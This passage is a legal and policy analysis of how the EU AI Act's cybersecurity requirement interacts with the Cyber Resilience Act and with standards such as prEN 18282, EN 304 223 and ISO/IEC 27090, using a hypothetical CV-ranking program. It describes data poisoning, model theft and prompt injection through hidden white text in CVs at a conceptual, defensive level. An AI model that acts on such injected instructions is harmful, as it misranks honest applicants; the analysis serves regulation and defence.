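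Paragraph 2 applies the AI Act's assessment procedure, in Article 43, to both sets of requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III of the AI Act, including recruitment, this procedure is internal control, in which the provider checks its own compliance. Biometric systems and many AI systems in regulated products can require assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. A notified body competent under the AI Act may also check the CRA requirements if its approval process confirmed that it meets the CRA's conditions for such bodies.

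Paragraph 3 makes an exception for products that need a stricter assessment under the CRA. These include many of the products it classes as "important", such as operating systems and password managers, or "critical", such as smart meter gateways. Where the AI Act would let the provider assess the product itself, the CRA's procedure applies to the CRA requirements instead. For example, the AI Act allows internal control for an AI system that manages a telecoms network and also serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. Under the CRA, however, network management systems are important products, and a manufacturer that has not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards needs an outside body to assess them. The provider must then complete two procedures, one for security and one for the AI Act's other requirements. According to Recital 51, the general rule should not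 reduce the level of assurance for important and critical products.

Under paragraph 4, manufacturers may also take part in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending regulation of July 2026 did not change the wording of Article 15(5), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) instead added a paragraph to Article 42, which deals with presumptions of conformity. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system within the scope of the CRA is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the CRA.

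The amendment therefore repeats an existing rule. According to Recital 19, its purpose is to improve the "visibility" of the link between the two laws, and the interplay between them "should not be affected". All three conditions remain, including the one about the declaration of conformity. The amendment helps providers that read only the AI Act find the rule, but it doesn't change the security they have to achieve.

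The amendment may make a small difference to timing. Article 12 of the CRA, like most of that law, applies from December 2027, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and the Commission. The new paragraph in the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026).

| Date | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
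|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on assessment bodies apply | |
| 2 August 2026 | | Article 42(3) applies |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | |
| 2 December 2027 | | High-risk rules apply to Annex III systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Main obligations apply | |
| 2 August 2028 | | High-risk rules apply to AI in products under EU safety law |

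For nine days in December 2027, the provider of a new recruitment system will have to comply with Article 15 while the CRA's main obligations are not yet in force. The provider could perhaps rely on Article 42(3) during those days, but only by issuing a CRA declaration before the CRA requires one. Few providers will launch a system in that period. Both laws have transitional rules for products already on the market, which stop applying to a product when its provider significantly changes its design.

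There is still no official guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules*, reported that the Commission would write some and had set up a joint group of CRA experts and national AI authorities, due to meet first on 26 November 2025. MLex's *EU AI, cyber resilience parties compile initial list of questions* lists the group's initial subjects: scope, overlapping security duties, definitions, conformity assessment and reporting. The Commission's March draft of the CRA guidance mentioned the AI Act only as something that further guidance "may" address. The final version came out in July, and the topics listed in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* do not include the AI Act.

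The Digital Omnibus is unlikely to fill the gap. It instructs the Commission to issue guidelines by 1 August 2027 and to request standards that serve two laws at once, but both tasks concern the product laws in Annex I of the AI Act, which do not include the CRA.

### The first CRA standards

The CRA's own harmonised standards could in principle supply the detail on AI that Annex I lacks. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that CEN and CENELEC published the first on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 others are in preparation. EN 40000-1-1 defines the vocabulary for the series, and EN 40000-1-2 sets out general principles and a risk management process. The Commission's announcement gives door locks, routers, browsers and password managers as examples of products and does not mention AI.

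Neither does the free part of the October 2025 enquiry draft of EN 40000-1-2, CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025). The free part includes the full table of contents and the text up to the start of the clause on risk management, and the published edition may differ. The draft's examples come from conventional software security. It suggests removing unnecessary interfaces and fixing the length of certain inputs to reduce the points open to attack. It also lists techniques that stop an intruder from running code in a computer's memory, as examples of defence in several layers. These techniques would not stop an attacker who hides instructions to an AI system in white text on a white page.

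The process would work for AI. The manufacturer describes the product and its use, decides which risks it will accept, identifies assets and threats, estimates the risks and treats them. Each step has a stated input, requirement and output, with criteria for assessing the result. A provider could list its model as an asset and hidden instructions as a threat. But a security team could follow every step without thinking of either, a weakness the process shares with ISO/IEC 27005.

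The manufacturer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the draft's guidance, it has to take account of the state of the art, the product's expected use and "applicable standards". Once prEN 18282 becomes a European standard, it would be hard to argue that it does not apply to a high-risk AI product. A manufacturer following the CRA standard could therefore end up consulting the AI standard anyway, although this guidance is in an informative clause and so is not binding.

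These standards also offer a second precedent for timing. EN 40000-1-2 was published just over thirteen months after its enquiry opened on 9 October 2025. That period included formal approval, which both standards passed in early October 2026, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions (2026). If prEN 18282 took as long, it would appear in mid-June 2027, before the high-risk rules apply but well after the Commission's request expires. A separate standard on handling vulnerabilities, CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026), was still at the enquiry stage in the spring of 2026.

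### Whether the CRA route replaces the draft

The preamble to the AI Act addresses, but does not settle, whether a provider whose product meets the CRA also needs prEN 18282 or something equivalent. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, the CRA risk assessment of a high-risk AI system should cover deliberate interference by outsiders, including attacks on AI-specific weaknesses, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

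One reading is that complying with the CRA is enough. The recital places attacks on AI inside the CRA risk assessment, so a provider that assesses them there and treats the risks it finds has done what both laws require. The general duty in Part I obliges the provider to act on the results, and the declaration of conformity records the outcome, which the provider can do without an AI standard. Taylor Wessing reads Article 12 roughly this way, and its summary of paragraph 1 mentions Parts I and II of Annex I but not the condition about the declaration. This reading also fits the purpose of Article 12. Deeming a provider compliant with Article 15 would seem to spare it no work if it first had to prove that compliance separately.

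On the other reading, the condition about the declaration adds a separate requirement. Meeting Parts I and II of Annex I is already a condition, so the legislators had no reason to add another unless a product could meet both parts and still fall short of Article 15. Recital 77 supports this reading because it treats a system as compliant only "in so far as" the declaration demonstrates it. The recital is also narrower than Article 15(5). Its examples include poisoning and adversarial attacks but not confidentiality attacks or model flaws, and it refers to considering risks where the article requires measures. A declaration of conformity is a short formal document, so the proof has to be in the technical documentation behind it.

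The second reading is stronger because it gives every condition in Article 12(1) an effect. It also answers the objection that the rule would save nothing, since the provider still avoids proving its conventional security twice and, in most cases, avoids a second assessment procedure. The provider must still produce evidence about attacks on AI.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider could produce that evidence with its own tests or another published framework instead of prEN 18282. But if the Commission cites the draft, a provider that follows it gains a legal presumption of conformity with the AI-specific part of Article 15(5), which is the part that the CRA standards seem least able to support. The CRA in turn covers much of the conventional security that the draft leaves out, so the two together cover a product that falls under both laws better than either does alone.

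### The CV-ranking program on the CRA route

The hypothetical company sells a program that employers install, so the CRA applies. Recruitment software is not on the CRA's lists of important or critical products, so the exception in Article 12(3) does not apply. The company can therefore assess itself against the CRA and the AI Act in one procedure, as Taylor Wessing said.

Under Annex I, recruiters would have to log in, the program would encrypt stored CVs and record changes to the ranking, and the employer could delete everything when the recruitment round ended. The CRA covers the program but not how the employer runs the servers underneath it, so the employer is still partly responsible if someone steals the server's administrator password.

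The company must also list the program's software components, but it is less clear whether the list has to include the language model the company obtained from another organisation. The CRA defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code", and a model's parameters are numbers, which may not count as code. A cautious provider would list the model anyway, since it is the component most exposed to model poisoning.

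Hidden text passes through all these protections because it arrives in a file that the program is meant to read. The company has to include hidden text in its risk assessment, choose measures such as reading only the visible text, test them and keep the results. Without those results, the company could sign a declaration covering Annex I but would have little evidence for the claim about Article 15.

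The CRA demands more after the sale. If a researcher finds a new way to hide text, the company must fix the weakness without delay and supply the update during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Manufacturers must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs. If each successful injection counts as exploiting a vulnerability, the company would have to report something that happens in every large recruitment round. MLex's list of questions includes reporting, and this example suggests why that question needs an answer.

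If the company offered the same program as an online service, the program would generally fall outside the CRA, and the company would have to prove compliance with all of Article 15(5) under the AI Act alone. It could follow EN 40000-1-2 voluntarily for conventional security, but that standard is designed to support the CRA and would give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. DLA Piper advises software companies to decide at the design stage, where they can, whether they are selling a product or a service, and to document their reasons. A company that sells both versions would save work by testing the program against attacks on AI once and using the results for both, since applicants can hide text in a CV however the employer runs the software.

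## The view that a common baseline of controls serves better

The AI Act's cybersecurity duty depends on what a system is for, while the Cyber Resilience Act's depends on how the company supplies it. A chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries and runs as an online service usually falls under neither, but attackers can still poison its training data or insert instructions into the pages it reads. Supporters of a common baseline therefore want one set of basic security measures that any organisation, in any country, can apply to any AI system.

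The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, which ran from May to August 2024, proposed such a baseline for all AI technologies in every sector, and the government wanted other countries to agree on it. Supply chains are a practical reason to start with a baseline. The organisation that trains a language model may not know whether a customer will use it to recommend films or to rank job applicants, and by the time the customer decides, the training is over. If security requirements depended only on the final use, the organisation would have had little reason to check the training data.

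### From a British code to a European Standard

The baseline builds on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. The UK government then drafted a voluntary code and asked for comments. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of those who answered the question, 80% supported a code that would become the basis for a global standard. But only 45% thought the code gave enough detail, and 32% thought it did not. The government called the 45% a majority and kept the provisions general because it did not want the code to be prescriptive.

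It also cut back the provisions on testing. Some respondents had found them too detailed, and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would. A text that leaves such questions open is easier to agree on, but the organisations that use it have to answer them themselves.

The UK government published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025. It took the code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published the text as a technical specification in April. After a vote by national standards bodies, it adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, just over ten months after the code was published. prEN 18282 took nineteen months from the start of the project to the public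 enquiry, though its drafters did not begin with a finished text.

### Who has to do what

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 72 provisions under 13 principles, arranged by the five stages of a system's life cycle.

| Stage | Principles | Main addressees |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers and system operators; also data custodians for 1 |
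| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Developers and system operators; also data custodians for 5 and 7; developers alone for 8 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support end-users and affected entities | System operators, with help from developers |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers and system operators |
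| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers and system operators |

Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control the data's permissions and integrity. One organisation can have several of these roles. In the CV-ranking example, the software company and the organisation that trained the original language model are both developers. The employer is a system operator, and also a data custodian for the CVs it collects.

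ETSI therefore gives the employer duties such as testing the program before deployment, logging its activity and preparing recovery plans for attacks on AI. prEN 18282 is written for the provider, which can only tell the employer what to do through the instructions for use. The baseline also gives duties to the supplier of the original model, even if it never sells a high-risk system. This wider coverage is probably the best practical argument for the baseline, because many attacks on the CV program would start or end outside the software company.

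The job applicant has no clear place in the scheme. Applicants do not use the program, so they are not end-users. They do not fit ETSI's definition of affected entities either, because it covers people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output, and a rejected applicant is directly affected. The wording, which ETSI kept from the British code, is probably a mistake.

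Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", which marks a requirement. The other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. The UK government expected anyone claiming to follow the code to meet at least every "shall". Much of the more demanding work is only recommended. Four of the six provisions on testing and three of the four on monitoring have no "shall". For example, an operator must keep logs but is only advised to analyse them. The government announced in its response that it had strengthened a provision on continuous monitoring from "should" to "shall", but the published code and the ETSI standard both still have "should".

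ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as TR 104 128, explains how to apply the provisions. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), it began as a guide that the government commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. The ETSI guide gives examples for each provision, based on four scenarios: a chatbot built on a rented model, a fraud detector that a software company trains from an open model, a large developer's language model, and a small organisation's open language model. The fraud detector is the closest to the CV program. Organisations don't have to follow the examples and can meet a provision in another way.

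ETSI assigned the method for assessing a system against the standard to a separate specification, TS 104 216. In January 2026, it also announced a report on generative AI that would focus on deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright (ETSI, 2026).

### How the baseline treats the main attacks

The main provision on data poisoning is about keeping records, because ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". It requires that "Developers shall document how they obtained the public training data", along with its source and its role in the model. The record should include the web address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that an attacker altered a website in March, the developer can check whether it copied the site that month.

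Such a record does not keep poisoned data out or show what the data did to the model. Other provisions require developers to check and clean data, and recommend that operators make sure they can restore a known good state. prEN 18282 has headings for all five kinds of measure against data poisoning. It also has a heading for testing resistance to poisoning, for which ETSI has no provision.

For pre-trained components, ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Anyone who intends to use a released model must rerun its evaluations, and a system operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing. The software company can use a hash to confirm that its copy of the language model matches the original, but the hash would also match if the original developer had unknowingly trained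 the model on poisoned data. Rerunning the evaluations may reveal the poisoning, but only if a test happens to trigger the hidden behaviour.

Prompt injection gets the least attention. ETSI mentions it once, in the introduction, as one of the things that distinguish AI from traditional software, but not in any of the 72 provisions. The nearest requirement is that systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but it doesn't specify how many attacks may succeed. A more practical rule allows an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which limits the damage a manipulated model can do. This rule would not help honest job applicants when another applicant manipulates the CV program, because the program needs no special permission to give that applicant a high score.

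prEN 18282 defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a short subclause on generative AI. The definition in the ETSI guide is looser and covers the use of prompts that "produce unintended or harmful outputs". This has one advantage. Most of the manipulated CVs that Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction, and the looser definition would cover them because it does not require one.

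To guard against theft, ETSI requires that "Developers shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or a model's parameters could be confidential. A developer that lets customers query its model through an API (an interface for other software) must take measures against attacks through that API, such as limiting the rate of queries. Rate limits make copying the model harder, but an attacker may still learn something from a few ordinary answers. For that risk, ETSI only recommends that developers check whether outputs allow users to reverse engineer the model or its training data. prEN 18282 has a separate subclause on confidentiality testing under "Verification and testing requirements", which suggests a firmer duty.

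The baseline covers more conventional cybersecurity than the draft does. ETSI requires access controls, separate environments for development, a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and tested plans for incidents and recovery. These requirements at least partly address attacks that use a stolen administrator password, which prEN 18282 leaves to other standards. Even so, the UK government advised organisations to treat its AI code as an addendum to its code for ordinary software.

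### A European Standard without a presumption of conformity

ETSI is one of the three European standards organisations that the EU recognises, along with CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. In that sense, EN 304 223 is further along than prEN 18282, which is still a draft.

EN 304 223 nevertheless gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission sent its request only to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI developed its standard from the British code outside that request. The Estonian standards body's entry for the ETSI standard has "None" in the field for directives or regulations. The standard refers to the AI Act only to explain how developers and operators relate to the Act's providers and deployers, and it has no annex mapping its provisions to Article 15.

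ETSI has separately compared the Act with its own work plan in a technical report (ETSI, 2025). Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee that wrote EN 304 223, said in *Polish presidency AI workshop* that the purpose was to identify gaps in the standards and ways to fill them.

A provider can still use EN 304 223 as part of its evidence for Article 15(5). The drafters of prEN 18282 could also borrow from the ETSI text, because the Commission told them to consider ETSI's work where appropriate.

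### ISO/IEC 27090 and the definition of data poisoning

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have produced their own text on attacks against AI, ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). The standard is for organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI. The Serbian standards body lists the publication date as 14 October 2026, about four years after work began.

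The ISO/IEC standard on security threats to AI systems gives guidance and sets no requirements. The draft was titled *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025). The published edition drops "guidance" from the title, but ISO's abstract still describes the content as guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats. An organisation can follow the advice, but it cannot pass or fail an assessment against it as it could with a list of requirements.

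ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on a specialist website, describes the standard of the same name, which covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on how the attack works, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. Annexes map the attacks to assets and stages of the life cycle. ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders, and notes that it covers threats that concern the system's owner. That viewpoint makes it easy to overlook harm to honest job applicants.

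The text has already influenced prEN 18282, whose definition of data poisoning comes from the 2025 draft with a slight change. In the original wording, the attacker manipulates training data "to affect" the system's behaviour, and prEN 18282 replaces "to affect" with "affecting". Read literally, the new wording describes a result rather than an aim, but an attempt that a filter stops should still count, because prEN 18282 defines an attack as an attempt.

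The draft's definition of data poisoning also covers data that a system uses during inference (when it produces its outputs) or retrieval (when it looks up documents to help it do so). For data poisoning, Article 15(5) and ETSI's definition mention only training data. Suppose the CV program consults recruiters' notes on earlier applicants, and someone alters a note. Under prEN 18282 this is data poisoning, although the training data is unchanged. If the altered note contains instructions to the model, it also fits the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection, and the provider will have to decide which set of measures applies.

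A less helpful addition by the drafters is a note that equates data poisoning with "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software. In that standard, the term means any processing of data other than moving it, including harmless calculations. The drafters could remove the note without losing anything, and they will need to check the definition against the published edition of ISO/IEC 27090 anyway.

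### Management standards for organisations

Two other international standards cover how an organisation manages its work. ISO/IEC's *Information security management systems* (2022), better known as ISO/IEC 27001, sets requirements for assessing and treating security risks and for improving the process over time. These requirements are generic, so a bakery and a bank can both apply them. ISO/IEC 42001 sets similar requirements for AI, covering policies, responsibilities and the assessment of an AI system's effects. Both have binding "shall" provisions, and an outside auditor can certify an organisation against either.

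For the CV program, an auditor would check whether the software company has a procedure for identifying risks, makes someone responsible for them and follows up on problems. The company could pass without the auditor testing the program on a CV with hidden text. A certificate still has some value to a customer, because a company that loses track of its models and data will struggle to protect them.

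Two headings in Annex B of prEN 18282 match the subjects of these standards, but the annex is informative, so a provider does not need either certificate to follow the draft. ETSI lists ISO/IEC 27001 only as background reading for its third principle, on threats and risks.

### What ENISA found in 2023

Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while the AI Act was still a proposal. They examined how far general standards could cover AI and argued that security measures for software can be transferred to it, because AI is essentially software. They also argued that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 (the general standard on quality management) could reduce some of the risks, given specific guidance on how to apply them.

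They also said that the right security measures depend on an analysis of the particular system, and that some techniques were still too immature to standardise fully. Existing standards did not seem to cover traceability, meaning a record of where data and AI components came from and how they changed, or to provide ways to measure robustness. There were also no standards for the skills and tools of the people who would assess AI systems under the Act.

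Bezombes and colleagues listed ISO/IEC 27090 as at the preparatory stage and thought it too early to judge its effect. Since then, the provisions on data sources and hashes in ETSI's EN 304 223 have filled part of the traceability gap, but not the robustness gap, because the standard contains no measure of robustness. Cadzow worked on both texts, so the omission was probably deliberate. A single measure for fraud detectors, chatbots and image classifiers would be very hard to write, and there had been little support for detailed testing rules in the British consultation.

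The 2023 report also warned against treating security separately from other qualities that make AI trustworthy. It gave the example of human oversight, which can reveal abnormal behaviour caused by an attack. In the CV program, a recruiter who reads a sample of applications provides oversight and may also catch hidden text. prEN 18282 leaves requirements on oversight to other standards, so a provider will have to connect oversight with security itself.

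### Whether a baseline shows that a product is secure enough

prEN 18282's reply to the case for a baseline follows from its aim of supporting Article 15(5), which requires each AI system's level of security to suit its purpose and risks. Its introduction says that the effect of a measure depends on the system's data, architecture, scale and real-world environment. The same input filter might be adequate for the parcel chatbot and inadequate for the CV program. An organisation can therefore carry out every baseline measure, or hold a certificate for its management system, without showing that a given product is secure enough for its use.

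The ETSI provisions support this objection. Developers must test a system as part of a security assessment before release, but no provision specifies what result is good enough. Suppose the software company finds that hidden text succeeds in three out of ten attempts. It has done the required test, but whether the program can "withstand" attacks is still a matter of opinion. ETSI also lets system operators choose controls by considering "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An employer might tolerate a few wrongly ranked CVs, but under the AI Act the harm to applicants also counts.

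Supporters of the baseline can argue that prEN 18282 is better only if its criteria are precise. The draft has a subclause headed "Acceptance criteria", but if this only requires providers to set their own, the two texts would differ more in legal effect than in substance. The baseline also covers employers and model suppliers directly, which a standard for providers cannot do.

The objection is still sound for high-risk systems. The software company could use EN 304 223 to organise its security work and ISO/IEC 27090 to look for threats it had missed, but it would still need evidence about how its own program performs under attack. EN 304 223 is the more useful text for the employer and the supplier of the original model, because it sets out what they should do.

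| | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Providers of AI systems | Mainly developers, system operators and data custodians | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Any organisation |
| Scope | AI-specific security of high-risk systems; optional for others | Baseline security of AI models and systems meant for deployment, including some conventional security | Threats specific to AI | Management of information security in general |
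| Binding words | Requirements in the main clauses; recommendations in Annex B | "Shall" in 49 of 72 provisions; only "should" in 23 | None; guidance only | "Shall", for the management system |
| Testing | Headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests, and for acceptance criteria | Security tests before release and deployment; independent testers recommended; no pass mark | Advice on detecting attacks | Audits of the management system; no prescribed tests of AI models |
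| Legal effect under the AI Act | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers, if the Commission cites the final standard | No presumption | No presumption | No presumption |

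## The critics: who writes the standard and who can read it

The presumption of conformity gives the people who write prEN 18282 influence that the writers of the ETSI and ISO/IEC texts lack. If the Commission cites the standard, the drafters' choices will partly decide how well the law protects people such as honest job applicants. Critics object to how the drafters make those choices. Most of the objections apply to every standard under the AI Act, but a few matter more for this one.

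### Who takes part

For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages for members of JTC 21. Of the 143 people it found, 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24), and only 13 came from civil society. The group objects that private companies are writing the rules for their own products, and that these rules then have legal force.

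The campaigners also described how a large company can gain influence through several national standards bodies, which hold the votes. A multinational may join the body in every country where it has a branch. One expert told the campaigners about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national body, which limits what an employer can gain, but the same companies help form that position.

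The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry supplied most of the participants, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026, however, it cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be closer than they look, because the campaigners' figures put 45% outside companies and consultancies, and some of the independents may be self-employed consultants. Outsiders cannot check this because CEN and CENELEC keep the questionnaire results on an internal platform.

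Headcounts are a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. CEN and CENELEC publish no membership list for Working Group 5, the group responsible for the draft. The draft's co-editor, Rob van der Veer, works for a consultancy, but much of the material he brought came from OWASP's free guide. According to the Commission, the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. This evidence is too limited to show whether industry captured the text.

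The wording of the draft is better evidence. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the AI Act's quality management standard partly because ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committees told the campaigners that the ISO definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. prEN 18282 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it contains both an organisational definition of risk and the Act's. The objection holds only if the clause on acceptable risk lets providers use the organisational definition.

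Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, see the problem as one of legitimacy. They accept that lawmakers need technical experts to fill in the detail, and that standards give companies legal certainty. But they argue that a standards body has no mandate to settle a contested moral question by itself, and may never get agreement if it waits for opposed interests to reach one. Their subject is bias, where people disagree about what fairness means. Security is easier, because whether hidden text changed a ranking in the CV program is a question of fact, and companies have their own reasons to stop attacks. But how many honest applicants may lose an interview before the program counts as insecure is a moral question, so on this point the objection also applies to prEN 18282.

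### Security expertise and the Commission's review

Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, raised objections specific to cybersecurity. The European Parliament had wanted a direct dialogue between the EU agency ENISA and the board of national authorities that helps apply the Act. The final text gave ENISA only a seat on an advisory forum, which the Commission consults about the standardisation request. CEN and CENELEC also sit on the forum, and they receive the request. Casarosa asked whether this double role would let them influence their own instructions.

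Some of ENISA's knowledge also reached the committee through Patrick Bezombes, lead author of the agency's 2023 report on AI standards, who was vice-chair of JTC 21 when the campaigners published their findings. That helps, but it depends on one person's career, whereas Parliament's amendment would have created a lasting duty. Casarosa also argued that Article 15 covers only the training of models and omits attacks on systems in use, such as model extraction. This criticism does not apply to the Act as adopted, because Article 15(5) lists both evasion and confidentiality attacks.

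The Commission's main reply to all these critics is that it checks the result. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Five come from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act, and only one from the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy. The Commission described that official as less actively involved, which is a weakness for a draft on cybersecurity. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing AI drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fit together. For the final review they will use a checklist that includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could reproduce the tests.

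That is a serious review if the officials apply it strictly. Principle 3 of prEN 18282 seems a likely place for them to find room for arbitrary choices, because it lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable". However, the Commission can only refuse to cite a weak text, not rewrite it, and it says that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

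According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, want the Commission to preside over politically contested digital standards in the form of "common specifications", a fallback that the AI Act already allows. Casarosa thought this fallback even less open than ordinary standardisation, because the Commission has to consult only the advisory forum and can then decide alone. She also doubted that the Commission's internal committees know enough about security threats. Common specifications would make it clearer who is responsible for the rules, but would not necessarily let more people influence them. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

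### What outsiders can see

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry, case 2025/1974/MIK, on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the standards' content or how the standards bodies produced it. The Court of Justice had held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor such work in detail.

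The European Commission replied that it accepts the duty to monitor but that the standards bodies are private organisations with their own rules. Those rules keep working documents inside the committees. The online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI.

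The last argument answers only part of the complaint. CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone. The campaigners, however, slightly overstated the secrecy. They quoted the code of conduct as a flat ban on revealing who takes part, but the full sentence is about using information from meetings that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. The committee has also made more effort than most to be open, with a public website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. Even so, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the trade unions' contribution to that effort, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

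Anjinho wrote on 30 April 2026 that important issues remained unresolved, and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She was satisfied that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to bring in more of civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions, which it can decline to follow. Her office announced the suggestions on 27 November.

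The most disputed decision in prEN 18282 was to leave out conventional cybersecurity. Because of the confidentiality rules, which apply to every AI standard, outsiders cannot learn what arguments were made for it, who made them, or whether anyone objected.

A change in the law could open the process further. Regulation 1025/2012 requires the standards bodies to inform the public and involve consumers, workers and small firms. The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace it (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). BEUC, which represents Europe's consumer organisations, had asked for a reform that reflects the status of harmonised standards as part of EU law (*For a standardisation governance act*, 2024). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late to affect how JTC 21 finishes the first edition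 of prEN 18282.

### The price of the text

Germany's DIN sells CEN-CENELEC's draft for 149.80 euros including tax as a PDF, or 191.70 euros on paper. The German edition is 57 pages long, and the draft may still change. ETSI publishes its own AI security standard for free. DIN's price is trivial for a company that sells high-risk AI, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to test the proposed defences, or to a rejected applicant who wants to know what the law required of the program that assessed them.

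The objection rests on the principle that people should be able to read the law without paying. The Court of Justice applied this principle to harmonised standards on 5 March 2024, after the Commission had refused requests from two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for copies of several standards. The Court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justifies their disclosure.

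The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, because until then the standard gives no presumption of conformity. On this reasoning, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, the quality management standard it has already cited, but not for prEN 18282. The European Ombudsman pointed out that the ruling also did not settle access to minutes, agendas or lists of participants.

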